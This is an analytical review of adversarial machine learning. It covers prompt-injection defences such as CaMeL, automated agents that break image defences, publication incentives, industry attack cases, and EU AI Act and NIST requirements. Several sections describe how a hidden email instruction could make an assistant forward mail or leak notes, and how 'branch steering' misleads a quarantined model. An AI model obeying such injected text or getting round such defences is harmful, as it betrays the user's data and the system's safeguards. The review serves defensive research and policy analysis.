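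### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

All twelve defences are meant to keep the model from following an attacker's instructions, or to detect when it has. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, published in 2025, on the assumption that a model reading untrusted text will sometimes obey it. CaMeL limits the damage by keeping the user's instructions separate from the data.

Suppose a user asks his assistant to put the dinner from Anna's latest email into his calendar. The email also contains a hidden request to forward the rest of his inbox to a stranger. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

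1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Anna's latest email, extracts the date, time and place, and creates a calendar entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every call to the mailbox and the calendar.
3. At the extraction step, a second, "quarantined" model reads the email. It has no access to the mailbox or calendar and can only return the values that the program asked for.
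4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against a security policy before each call.

The program has no step that forwards mail, and nothing in the email can add one because the planning model never reads it. This holds however the attacker words the hidden request, so CaMeL can stop an injection without detecting it.

The guarantee covers which actions the assistant takes, but not whether the values it uses are correct. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong date for the user's dinner.

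The labels matter when private data is involved. If the user wants the assistant to use his notes to answer Anna, a deceived quarantined model could copy the notes into the reply, and the program would send them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked analysis of a very similar case, in which the notes can leak if there are no labels. Adding labels stops all messages from going out under that plan, whatever the quarantined model does. This seems to block honest replies too, so a usable assistant would have to ask the user for permission.

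Even labels don't cover every program. If the assistant replies "yes" when the notes show a free evening and "no" otherwise, the recipient learns something about the notes, even though neither word comes from them. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap, but the proof doesn't cover it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

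### What the protection costs

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, but on four of the five models it reduced the share of completed tasks more than any other defence. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also cut that share by a quarter to a half.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes CaMeL's cost as comparatively modest. This description and Ma and colleagues' may both be right, but for different models. Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL mostly on small, cheap models, which are worse at writing programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the cost will fall as models get better at planning.

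Better planning won't remove this drawback entirely, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Of the 57 tasks in AutoDojo's main test, 36 depend on outside material for some detail, such as the amount on a bill. Another four depend on it for the action itself. For example, if the task is to do whatever is on a to-do list, a planner that isn't allowed to read the list can't write the program.

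Requests that let outside material decide the assistant's action are also the most dangerous. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, though the first figure rests on only 24 cases. False information can be enough to mislead the assistant when the outside material decides, so a filter that looks for instructions may miss the attack.

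CaMeL also needs someone to write security policies for each application. When another team tested it on AgentDyn, a second and more varied set of tasks, it completed none of them with any model they tried. The attack success rate was also zero, but this doesn't show that the defence works, because an assistant that does nothing can't carry out an attack.

Ma and colleagues' own design, ROPE, checks only where the sensitive details of an action came from, such as the recipient of a payment. In their main test, it lowered performance by at most 7 percentage points and kept attack success low. That would be a much better trade-off than CaMeL's if it holds up, but so far these results come from ROPE's designers, and the field's history is a good reason to wait for independent results.

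AutoDojo is also a rather weak test of CaMeL, because it mainly varies the wording of an injection, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on wording. A properly adaptive attacker would target the values or the policies. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tried something like this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

The planning model has to write instructions in advance for everything that might appear on a screen it can't see. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in an ordinary assistant benchmark. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones.

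An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could influence which branch the agent took by misleading the quarantined model about what was on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Policies are of little help because the same click may close a window or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing several sources of information about the screen, but they expect any defence of this kind to work only some of the time. The architecture stops injected commands, but its designers still have to deal with adversarial examples.

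### Did the design need a long run of attacks?

Kai Greshake and colleagues described prompt injection through outside material in 2023. That same year, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models, which is the basic idea behind CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces CaMeL's labels to work on information flow that began in 1977. CaMeL came out in March 2025, seven months before *The Attacker Moves Second*.

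So the designers had to know that text can carry instructions and ask what an attacker could do with that, but they didn't need a catalogue of successful injections. This fits the weaker version of the design claim, as did the spam filter that ignores innocent words. One refinement, the labels, did depend on noticing a further kind of attack. Willison's split protects the choice of actions, but an attacker could still tamper with the data passed to an action that the planner had chosen correctly.

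The broken defences may also have influenced CaMeL's design and given companies a reason to use it. Five of CaMeL's ten authors later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, and some of them had spent years breaking image defences. That experience probably influenced their decision to stop relying on detection. CaMeL makes an assistant much less capable, so few companies would bother with it if filters really blocked 99% of attacks, and the re-tests are the main evidence that filters don't.

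### Agents that break defences

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the testing of image defences. In 2025 Tramèr helped build AutoAdvExBench, which measures how well AI agents can test these defences.

Carlini and colleagues narrowed about 612,000 research papers down to 211 that proposed distinct image defences and came with code. Most of the code wouldn't run, even after they spent a few hours on each paper's code. They ended up with 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers. This is a problem for the test claim, because outsiders can't easily attack a defence they can't run.

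The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, which reimplements published ideas as simply as possible. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions that stay within the usual limits on how much an image may change. The agent has broken the defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

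By that standard, even a perfect agent probably wouldn't score 100%. For example, Mądry's adversarially trained network would count as unbroken, because its 47% accuracy under attack is more than half of its 87% accuracy on clean images.

The latest published scores are from July 2025:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Defences in research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
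| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The scores come from the conference version of Carlini and colleagues' paper. The first two models are almost equal on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the defences in research code. A developer who judged an agent's danger by the exercises would have missed most of the improvement.

The earlier results show where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released between those two models, ran 31 of the 51 research defences in the required form. It obtained gradients from 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11. So in 29 of its 40 failures, it never obtained a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

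The agents never found the right way round defences that hid their gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had published methods for doing so in 2018. Giving an agent the paper that broke a particular defence didn't help much. The agents at the time lacked skill in applying known attacks to unfamiliar code, and many human designers had gone wrong in the same way.

These scores are more than a year old, so they are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since found better algorithms for attacking language models than those already known, and proposes that any new defence be tested, at a minimum, against this kind of automated search.

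### What cheap attacks change for defenders

Running the AutoAdvExBench agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the higher price, attacking all 75 defences would cost about $280, less than a day of a specialist's time. Designers could run such an agent before publishing a defence, and reviewers could do so before accepting the paper. This would reduce the attacker's advantage of moving second, because the defender could try many of the attacks first.

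Designers may start building defences just to beat the agent, as they did with the checklist for hidden gradients. Nasr and colleagues ask designers not to treat their automated attacks as a target. In their study, people still found attacks that the automated search had missed, so a defence that withstands an agent still needs expert testing.

Attackers benefit too, especially where they can keep trying. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives attack success rates for several models current in July 2026. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 20.0%, compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent chance of success, the 15-attempt rate would be about 38%, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

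That is a large improvement, and it came from the models themselves. Whether 2% is low enough depends on what the assistant can do. It may be fine if the assistant only summarises news. If it can make payments, an attacker who can email a million people would find even a much lower rate attractive, as spammers do. Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

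Attacks that take little effort are therefore most damaging to defences that work mainly by using up the attacker's time. Messy research code accidentally gave image defences some of this protection, which will fade as agents get better at reading code. The part of CaMeL's guarantee that covers actions doesn't depend on how much effort the attacker makes, because repeated attempts can't add a step to a program that the planning model has already written.

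Automated attacks also weaken the case for studying attacks before defences. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers already don't regard breaking one more image defence as a contribution, and expect a new attack paper to reveal a weakness that many defences share. If an agent can do the routine breaking for a few dollars, skilled people are better employed looking for new kinds of attack, such as branch steering, or working on the harder problem of making a defence like CaMeL useful enough that people will leave it switched on.

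## The research literature: more attack papers than defence papers

Researchers publish more papers on attacking AI systems than on defending them, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how one counts. The gap is clearest at security conferences, where attack papers outnumbered defence papers by more than two to one in two separate counts. The choice of attacks may be a bigger problem than their number, because many papers assume an attacker with more data or better access than most companies would allow.

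### Counting the papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 to 1, among the works cited by 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which are reviews that organise the research on a fairly mature topic. Zhang labelled each work by its main contribution. An attack paper finds or improves a way to exploit a weakness, and a defence paper offers a way to prevent, detect or limit such attacks or proves that they fail. The count excludes duplicates, surveys, datasets and papers in which neither side dominated.

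This method measures what reviewers chose to cite, which depends on the topics they chose to review. One of the 16 reviews is about black-box attacks and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another is about certified robustness and cites 19 and 162. Leaving out either one changes the result a great deal:

| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
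| All 16, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| All but the one on black-box attacks, with duplicates | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| All but the one on certified robustness, with duplicates | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

Removing duplicates cuts the attack entries by 18% but the defence entries by only 8%, so the reviews tend to cite the same attacks repeatedly.

The labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools that hide people from facial recognition as attacks, because they work by fooling a model. People who use them would call them defences, as artists do with Glaze. Swapping the labels in that one review lowers the ratio of attack to defence papers, counting duplicates, from 1.40 to 1.26.

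Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across another set of surveys. This is the mean of 15 separate ratios, which exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey had a ratio of 5 to 1 and another of the same size had 1 to 5, their ratios would average 2.6 even though the two together were balanced. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys instead gives 627 to 374, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also lists a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers but gives no ratio for it. Including it lowers the overall ratio to 1.45 to 1.

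The difference between security and AI venues is more informative. Among the papers in the 16 reviews, security venues had published 189 on attacks and 90 on defences (2.10 to 1), while AI venues had published 332 and 297 (1.12 to 1). Some of this difference probably comes from the same two reviews, since proofs of robustness tend to appear at machine-learning conferences. But *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) independently supports the figure for security venues. It covers all 88 papers on the subject that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, of which only 24 dealt with defences, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

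### Why attacks are easier to publish

Zhang's main explanation is that attacks are easier to demonstrate than defences. A researcher can publish an attack by showing that one version of one model fails under favourable conditions, but a researcher publishing a defence has to show that it works on many models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slow or inaccurate. For example, gradient inversion attacks reconstruct people's private data from the updates they send in federated learning. These attacks often work best when an update comes from a single training example, but a defence has to work under much more realistic conditions.

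Part of this difference is unavoidable, because one successful attack refutes a defence. Reviewers also have good reason to be strict about defences, since so many image defences have been broken. But neither point justifies being lenient about whether an attack could happen.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers are lenient in this way, and that they often reject defences merely because they suspect the tests were inadequate. They argue from experience rather than a count of reviews, but they examine one attack paper closely. It concerns a hospital system that flags staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have full access to the detection model and to know at least part of the access log. According to Eykholt and colleagues, 30% of one week's log would be about 24,700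 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Someone with enough access to get the rest could probably bypass the detector.

Zhang suggests several other causes. Each new model gives researchers a chance to publish an old attack on a new target. Demonstrating an attack may take only laboratory equipment, while the defence requires a company to redesign its hardware. A defence against one threat can also make another worse, for instance by improving robustness but weakening privacy, so its designers have more to check. And companies may keep their defences secret. If secrecy explains much of the imbalance in published papers, the real imbalance between attacks and defences is smaller than it appears.

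### Is the imbalance a mistake?

One could defend the imbalance by arguing that a young field should map the threats before it builds protections, since early defences may be aimed at the wrong thing. Zhang takes this view seriously and notes that attack research can also show that a threat is weaker than people thought. Zhang's answer is that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured. Instead, attack papers pulled ahead around 2016, and the largest gap in any one year came in 2021. (The gap shrinks after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time reviewers take to start citing new work.)

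That answer is weaker than it looks, because Zhang measures the gap as a difference in the number of papers. If a field goes from 20 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 200 and 100, the gap grows from 10 to 100 but the ratio stays the same. The early phase also restarts as new kinds of system appear. Researchers had good reason to map prompt injection in 2023, even if they already understood image classifiers well.

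Zhang's argument is stronger for mature topics such as image classifiers, where Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attacks to break thirteen defences. But this doesn't show that the field needs more defence papers. Zhang also discusses the view that useful defences already exist and organisations don't use them. For example, almost nobody checked PubFig's hashes. Zhang accepts that this is part of the problem and wants more support for engineering and maintenance as well as for published defences. Zhang does not want fewer attack papers, and leaves open how to change the incentives.

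### Three cases from industry

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at technology companies, describe what attackers face and do outside the laboratory. Their first case is Facebook's system against spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. He has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, which makes it hard to send the system thousands of test pictures in a short time.
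2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. Only the fourth examines the content, with the kind of neural network that research papers usually attack.

When Facebook blocks a spammer, he typically can't tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Most of the attacks on image classifiers described earlier would be useful only at the fourth layer.

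The second case is the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, which looked at pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. Using methods that don't require gradients, the attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100 possible adversarial examples, blurred its logo in 23, and left out the name in 16.

The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. A page that fooled the detector would have received a confident "harmless" rating, so it would not have been among the uncertain ones. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, so they could have missed the usual gradient attacks, which aim for changes that people can't see. They acknowledge that, without asking the attacker, it is extremely difficult to prove how a given page was made.

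Their third case is a competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Place | Queries to the detectors | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 after waiting to see how others did |
| 2 | 343 | Did not publish their method |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
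| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack would be the most efficient. But a criminal might well prefer the fourth team's method, because queries can cost less than an expert's time. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about adversarial examples. He said the main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious traces, not the optimisation.

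### How much access companies give

An attack that works in a paper may need access that real systems don't offer. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack. Every kind was possible for at least some respondents. White-box evasion, the setting of most of the image research described earlier, was possible in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

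Papers often assume the attacker has too much access, even when the kind of attack is realistic. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed the attacker could change between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of survey respondents got that share of their data from public sources, and about 30% used no public data. Research on federated learning had made similarly generous assumptions about attackers' access to phones.

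Grosse and colleagues also found that most black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, while only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. This comparison understates how practical the attacks are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, so their systems would all be exposed.

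The survey covers only access that the respondents knew about and said they allowed, and an attacker who breaks in has more access than that. The survey also dates from mid-2023 and left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to assistants that read email and web pages from strangers.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

If few companies face a serious attack, most may be better off with an ordinary model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out this argument as a comparison of costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy it would lose by becoming robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the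 robust model is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the expected cost of the ordinary model and the right side is that of the robust one. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

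Few robust models come that close, and Mądry's CIFAR-10 network reached only about 87% on clean images. But the result depends heavily on how much a successful attack costs the victim. If it costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model needs only about 86%, and Mądry's network would just qualify. However, the network's accuracy under attack was only 47%. At that accuracy, an attack would have to cost about 17 times as much as an ordinary mistake for the network to qualify. Raff and colleagues point out that attacks can cost far more than that, for example if a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

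They prefer to make attacks rarer by changing the system around the model:

- A company can sign each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering shows.
- It can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query the model.
- It can retrain the model every few months, which makes old attacks less likely to work.
- It can have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which also gives an estimate of how common attacks are.

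One case Raff and colleagues discuss is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial-recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign their invoices with a cryptographic key, which would have helped more than a better face classifier.

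Monitoring can help too, because black-box attackers usually send many similar queries while they search. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. A standard black-box attack eventually succeeded in all 100 trials without monitoring, but in only 13 when a monitor compared each query with recent ones. Attackers who put enough innocent queries between their attack queries nearly always got through, but this takes more time and may cost more money. The monitor would therefore fail a strict adaptive test but still be useful to a company that can respond to an alarm.

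Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company. This may be right for a company that collects and labels its own data, but not for a developer who trains on web data, which attackers can poison very cheaply by buying expired domains. They do recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies whose models go into other people's products. Their clearest example is the antivirus maker Cylance. Anyone could buy its product, take it apart and find strings of text that made malicious files look harmless. This worked like the good word attack on spam filters, and they see robust machine learning as one of the few workable defences against it.

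### What the recent evidence can and cannot settle

In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Among more than 1,600 reports, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search is a crude test, though, because journalists rarely use researchers' terms. The database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

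Newer collections classify incidents by type. In *RiskNet* (2026), which draws on news stories, 9.09% of incidents concern security weaknesses in AI systems or attacks on them. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.16%, and fraud and manipulation for another 11.75%. Attacks that use AI therefore seem to make the news more often than attacks on AI. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) takes about 95% of its 6,639 classified incidents from databases of software vulnerabilities. These entries are evidence that flaws exist and that people report them, but a flaw can be listed without anyone having exploited it.

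Companies have often been slow to prepare. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews at 28 organisations, where most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems, and a study of 72 practitioners, who put functionality ahead of security. Some vendors now invite outsiders to report flaws through bug bounties and disclosure policies, which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended such programmes in 2022, partly to give researchers access to real systems.

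A researcher who studies sophisticated attacks can reply that few cases may be known only because nobody notices them. Grosse and colleagues wrote that the real threat may be higher than their survey suggests. They had asked how detectable attacks were, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were of no use. Attackers may also have had little reason to bother so far. Raff and colleagues expect this to change as companies fix their ordinary security problems and fooling the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

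The strength of this reply depends on the attack. A bank that loses money to fraud will eventually notice, even if it never learns how the fraudster fooled its model. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, so a lack of reported backdoors is only weak evidence that none exist. Low stakes are also a weaker explanation for phishing, where criminals have had a strong motive for years and still seem to succeed with cropped logos.

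### Topics that researchers favoured and neglected

Whatever the true number of sophisticated attacks, researchers have concentrated on a narrow range of them:

| | In the research | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | 63% of the 88 security papers used images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 53% of Grosse's respondents had at most 1,000 features per example, fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image |
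| Kind of model | 89% of the 88 papers considered only neural networks | Companies also use simpler models, especially on tables of business data |
| Kind of attack | 52% of the 88 papers considered evasion | Practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft |
| Setting | 20% of the 88 papers experimented on real systems | The model is one component among many |

(The row on attacks combines the count by Apruzzese and colleagues with a finding that *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites. What practitioners worry about isn't necessarily what will harm them.)

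Images are convenient for research because the datasets are public and the limits on an attacker are easy to write down. But the focus on them drew attention away from attackers who are limited to fewer than 100 queries or cannot see any output, and from the human effort an attack takes. More than a quarter of the 88 papers do not mention economics.

Several of these neglected topics need more attack research. Nobody can tell whether a monitor or a limit on queries is good enough without trying to get past it using realistic resources. A conference that simply accepted more defence papers could get more defences for image classifiers. It would probably do more good to ask researchers writing either kind of paper who the attacker is, what resources the attack would take and what easier options the attacker has.

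## Laws and standards: attack types written into requirements

Companies have been slow to prepare for attacks on their models, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require "high-risk" AI systems to withstand them. The Act names several types of attack that researchers had already defined. The requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards that should explain them are late.

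### From guidelines to law

In 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. One of their principles, "technical robustness and safety", included resilience against attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces how later documents classified this resilience. A Commission white paper still listed it under robustness in 2020, but the first draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity in 2021, where it stayed.

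The law therefore uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do. In Article 15, it means coping with unintended errors and faults, such as those caused by a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different. The article covers what researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, so an engineer who read only the paragraph on robustness would miss it.

The split also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts accidents as cyber threats. Nolte and colleagues think this could cause confusion, because a certificate under that law can serve as proof that a system meets whichever of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers.

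### The attacks that Article 15 names

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks:

| Attack named in Article 15 | How the law describes it | Closest research terms |
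|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data set | Data poisoning, including most backdoors |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | Supply-chain poisoning, which is only part of what researchers call model poisoning |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Evasion |
| Confidentiality attacks | No description | Privacy attacks, such as working out whether a person's record was in the training data, or copying the model |

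(The list ends with "model flaws", which are weaknesses rather than a type of attack.)

The second row omits false updates from clients in federated learning, the subject of most research on model poisoning. These updates are not pre-trained components or, strictly speaking, part of the training data. The general duty to resist attacks probably covers them anyway, since the list gives only what the measures must "include".

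The third row is broader than much of the research, because the law doesn't require the attacker's change to be small. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the face checks of ID.me, an identity service, in a $2.5 million benefit fraud. A wig changes an image more than any pixel limit in the research allows, but the resulting photo is clearly an input designed to make a model err. The same wording arguably covers prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't mention.

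Article 15 is weaker on measurement. It requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. It also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Because the law treats attacks under cybersecurity, it is unclear whether those benchmarks must include attacks.

### NIST's taxonomy

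Article 15 gives each attack a few words at most. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, known as NIST AI 100-2, is much more detailed. It first separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, and then sorts attacks by four questions:

- At what stage does the attack happen, during training or after deployment?
- What does the attacker want? He may want to make the system unusable (availability), make it produce the outputs he prefers (integrity) or extract private information (privacy). For generative AI there is a fourth goal, getting round restrictions on misuse.
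- What can he control or do? The options for predictive AI include changing training data, labels, model parameters, source code or test inputs, and sending queries.
- How much does he know about the system?

In NIST's taxonomy, a backdoor in a credit model is usually an integrity attack on predictive AI. Its code is NISTAML.023, and the code for evasion is NISTAML.022. These codes let a bank and its auditor check that they mean the same attack. The taxonomy is voluntary, however, and creates no legal duties.

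It also records real cases of poisoning, which show that this attack type in Article 15 occurs outside laboratories. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Others submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to a malware-sharing service, which caused misclassification. In both cases, the systems kept learning from material that strangers sent in.

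The taxonomy lists only three kinds of defence against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which means proving properties of a network mathematically. All three need extra computation and sacrifice some accuracy for robustness. In federated learning, determined attackers can get round the robust aggregation rules meant to stop false updates. Capping updates and adding noise for privacy help somewhat but usually lower accuracy.

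Some of these limits may be permanent. Florian Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so detection is not an easier alternative. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". They add that a more robust model may be less accurate and less fair. This is difficult for a provider with a legal duty to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy as well as security. They deliberately do not specify how much risk an organisation should accept.

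### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do serious harm across the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and conduct and document adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release, and that the testers may be internal or independent.

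Article 55's duty to test is close to the test claim but less strict. The claim requires adaptive attacks to fail, whereas Article 55 requires providers to test their models to find and reduce risks, so a provider could comply even if some attacks succeed. This is sensible, because hardly any language model would be legal if the law required every adaptive attack to fail.

Leaving the tests to the provider is harder to justify. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences, and the designers of most of them had tested their own work and reported almost no successful attacks. The phrase "state of the art" offers some protection, since a test that only repeats last year's jailbreaks would hardly qualify.

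### Dates and missing standards

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 the EU postponed those on high-risk systems. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 15, stand-alone systems, such as those for credit or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
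| Article 15, systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation gives late standards as one reason for the postponement. The AI Act states requirements in general terms and relies on European standards bodies to supply the detail. If the Commission accepts a standard, it becomes "harmonised", and anyone who follows it is legally presumed to comply. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. As late as July 2026, Data Protection Report (2026) said the extra time would allow the standards committee to publish the AI Act standards.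 ETSI, a third standards body, has issued baseline security requirements for AI, but following them would give a provider the same legal presumption only if the Commission accepted them as harmonised.

Systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in that law. The Omnibus has now added a matching paragraph to the AI Act. Relying on the Cyber Resilience Act saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but its effectiveness depends largely on whether assessors used to ordinary software will look for poisoned data.

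### A bank's federated credit model

Suppose ten European banks jointly train a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Each bank keeps its own customers' records, and one bank runs the server and takes on the provider's legal duties. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk uses, so Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027. If the banks start using the model before then, it stays exempt until they significantly change its design, and they could argue that routine retraining does not count as a significant change.

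*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) sets out an order of work that suits this case. Developers start with the technique's known weaknesses, write a threat model, look for vulnerabilities, choose countermeasures and evaluate the result. The lead bank's threat model might include an intruder at a partner bank, an applicant who wants a loan he can't repay, and an outsider who wants to know who has borrowed money.

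The intruder could send false updates. The reassuring results for phones don't carry over, because one bank in ten takes part in every round. If the server caps each update at length $\tau$ and averages $n$ of them, replacing one honest update with a false one moves the average by at most

$$\frac{2\tau}{n}$$

With 5,000 phones that is $0.0004\,\tau$, but with ten banks it is $0.2\,\tau$, or 500 times as much. So the lead bank should probably also try a robust aggregation rule. It would need to measure the rule's accuracy without an attack as well, since a bank with unusual customers may look like an attacker. Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties, which clearly includes an intruder but perhaps not a dishonest partner bank. The lead bank should prepare for both, because an intruder's updates would look the same as a dishonest partner's.

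To test the model against the applicant, the bank first needs a list of what he can change. He can misstate his rent or move a debt to a relative, but he can't easily alter his repayment record at another bank. Testers could take 1,000 applications that the model rightly refuses and search for changes from the list that get them approved. If they succeed with 150, the model withstands such changes on at most 85% of these applications. If the model simply added up points for each answer, the bank could calculate the worst case exactly instead of relying on a search, as with the simplest spam filters. That is a good reason to consider a plain scorecard, even if a neural network is slightly more accurate.

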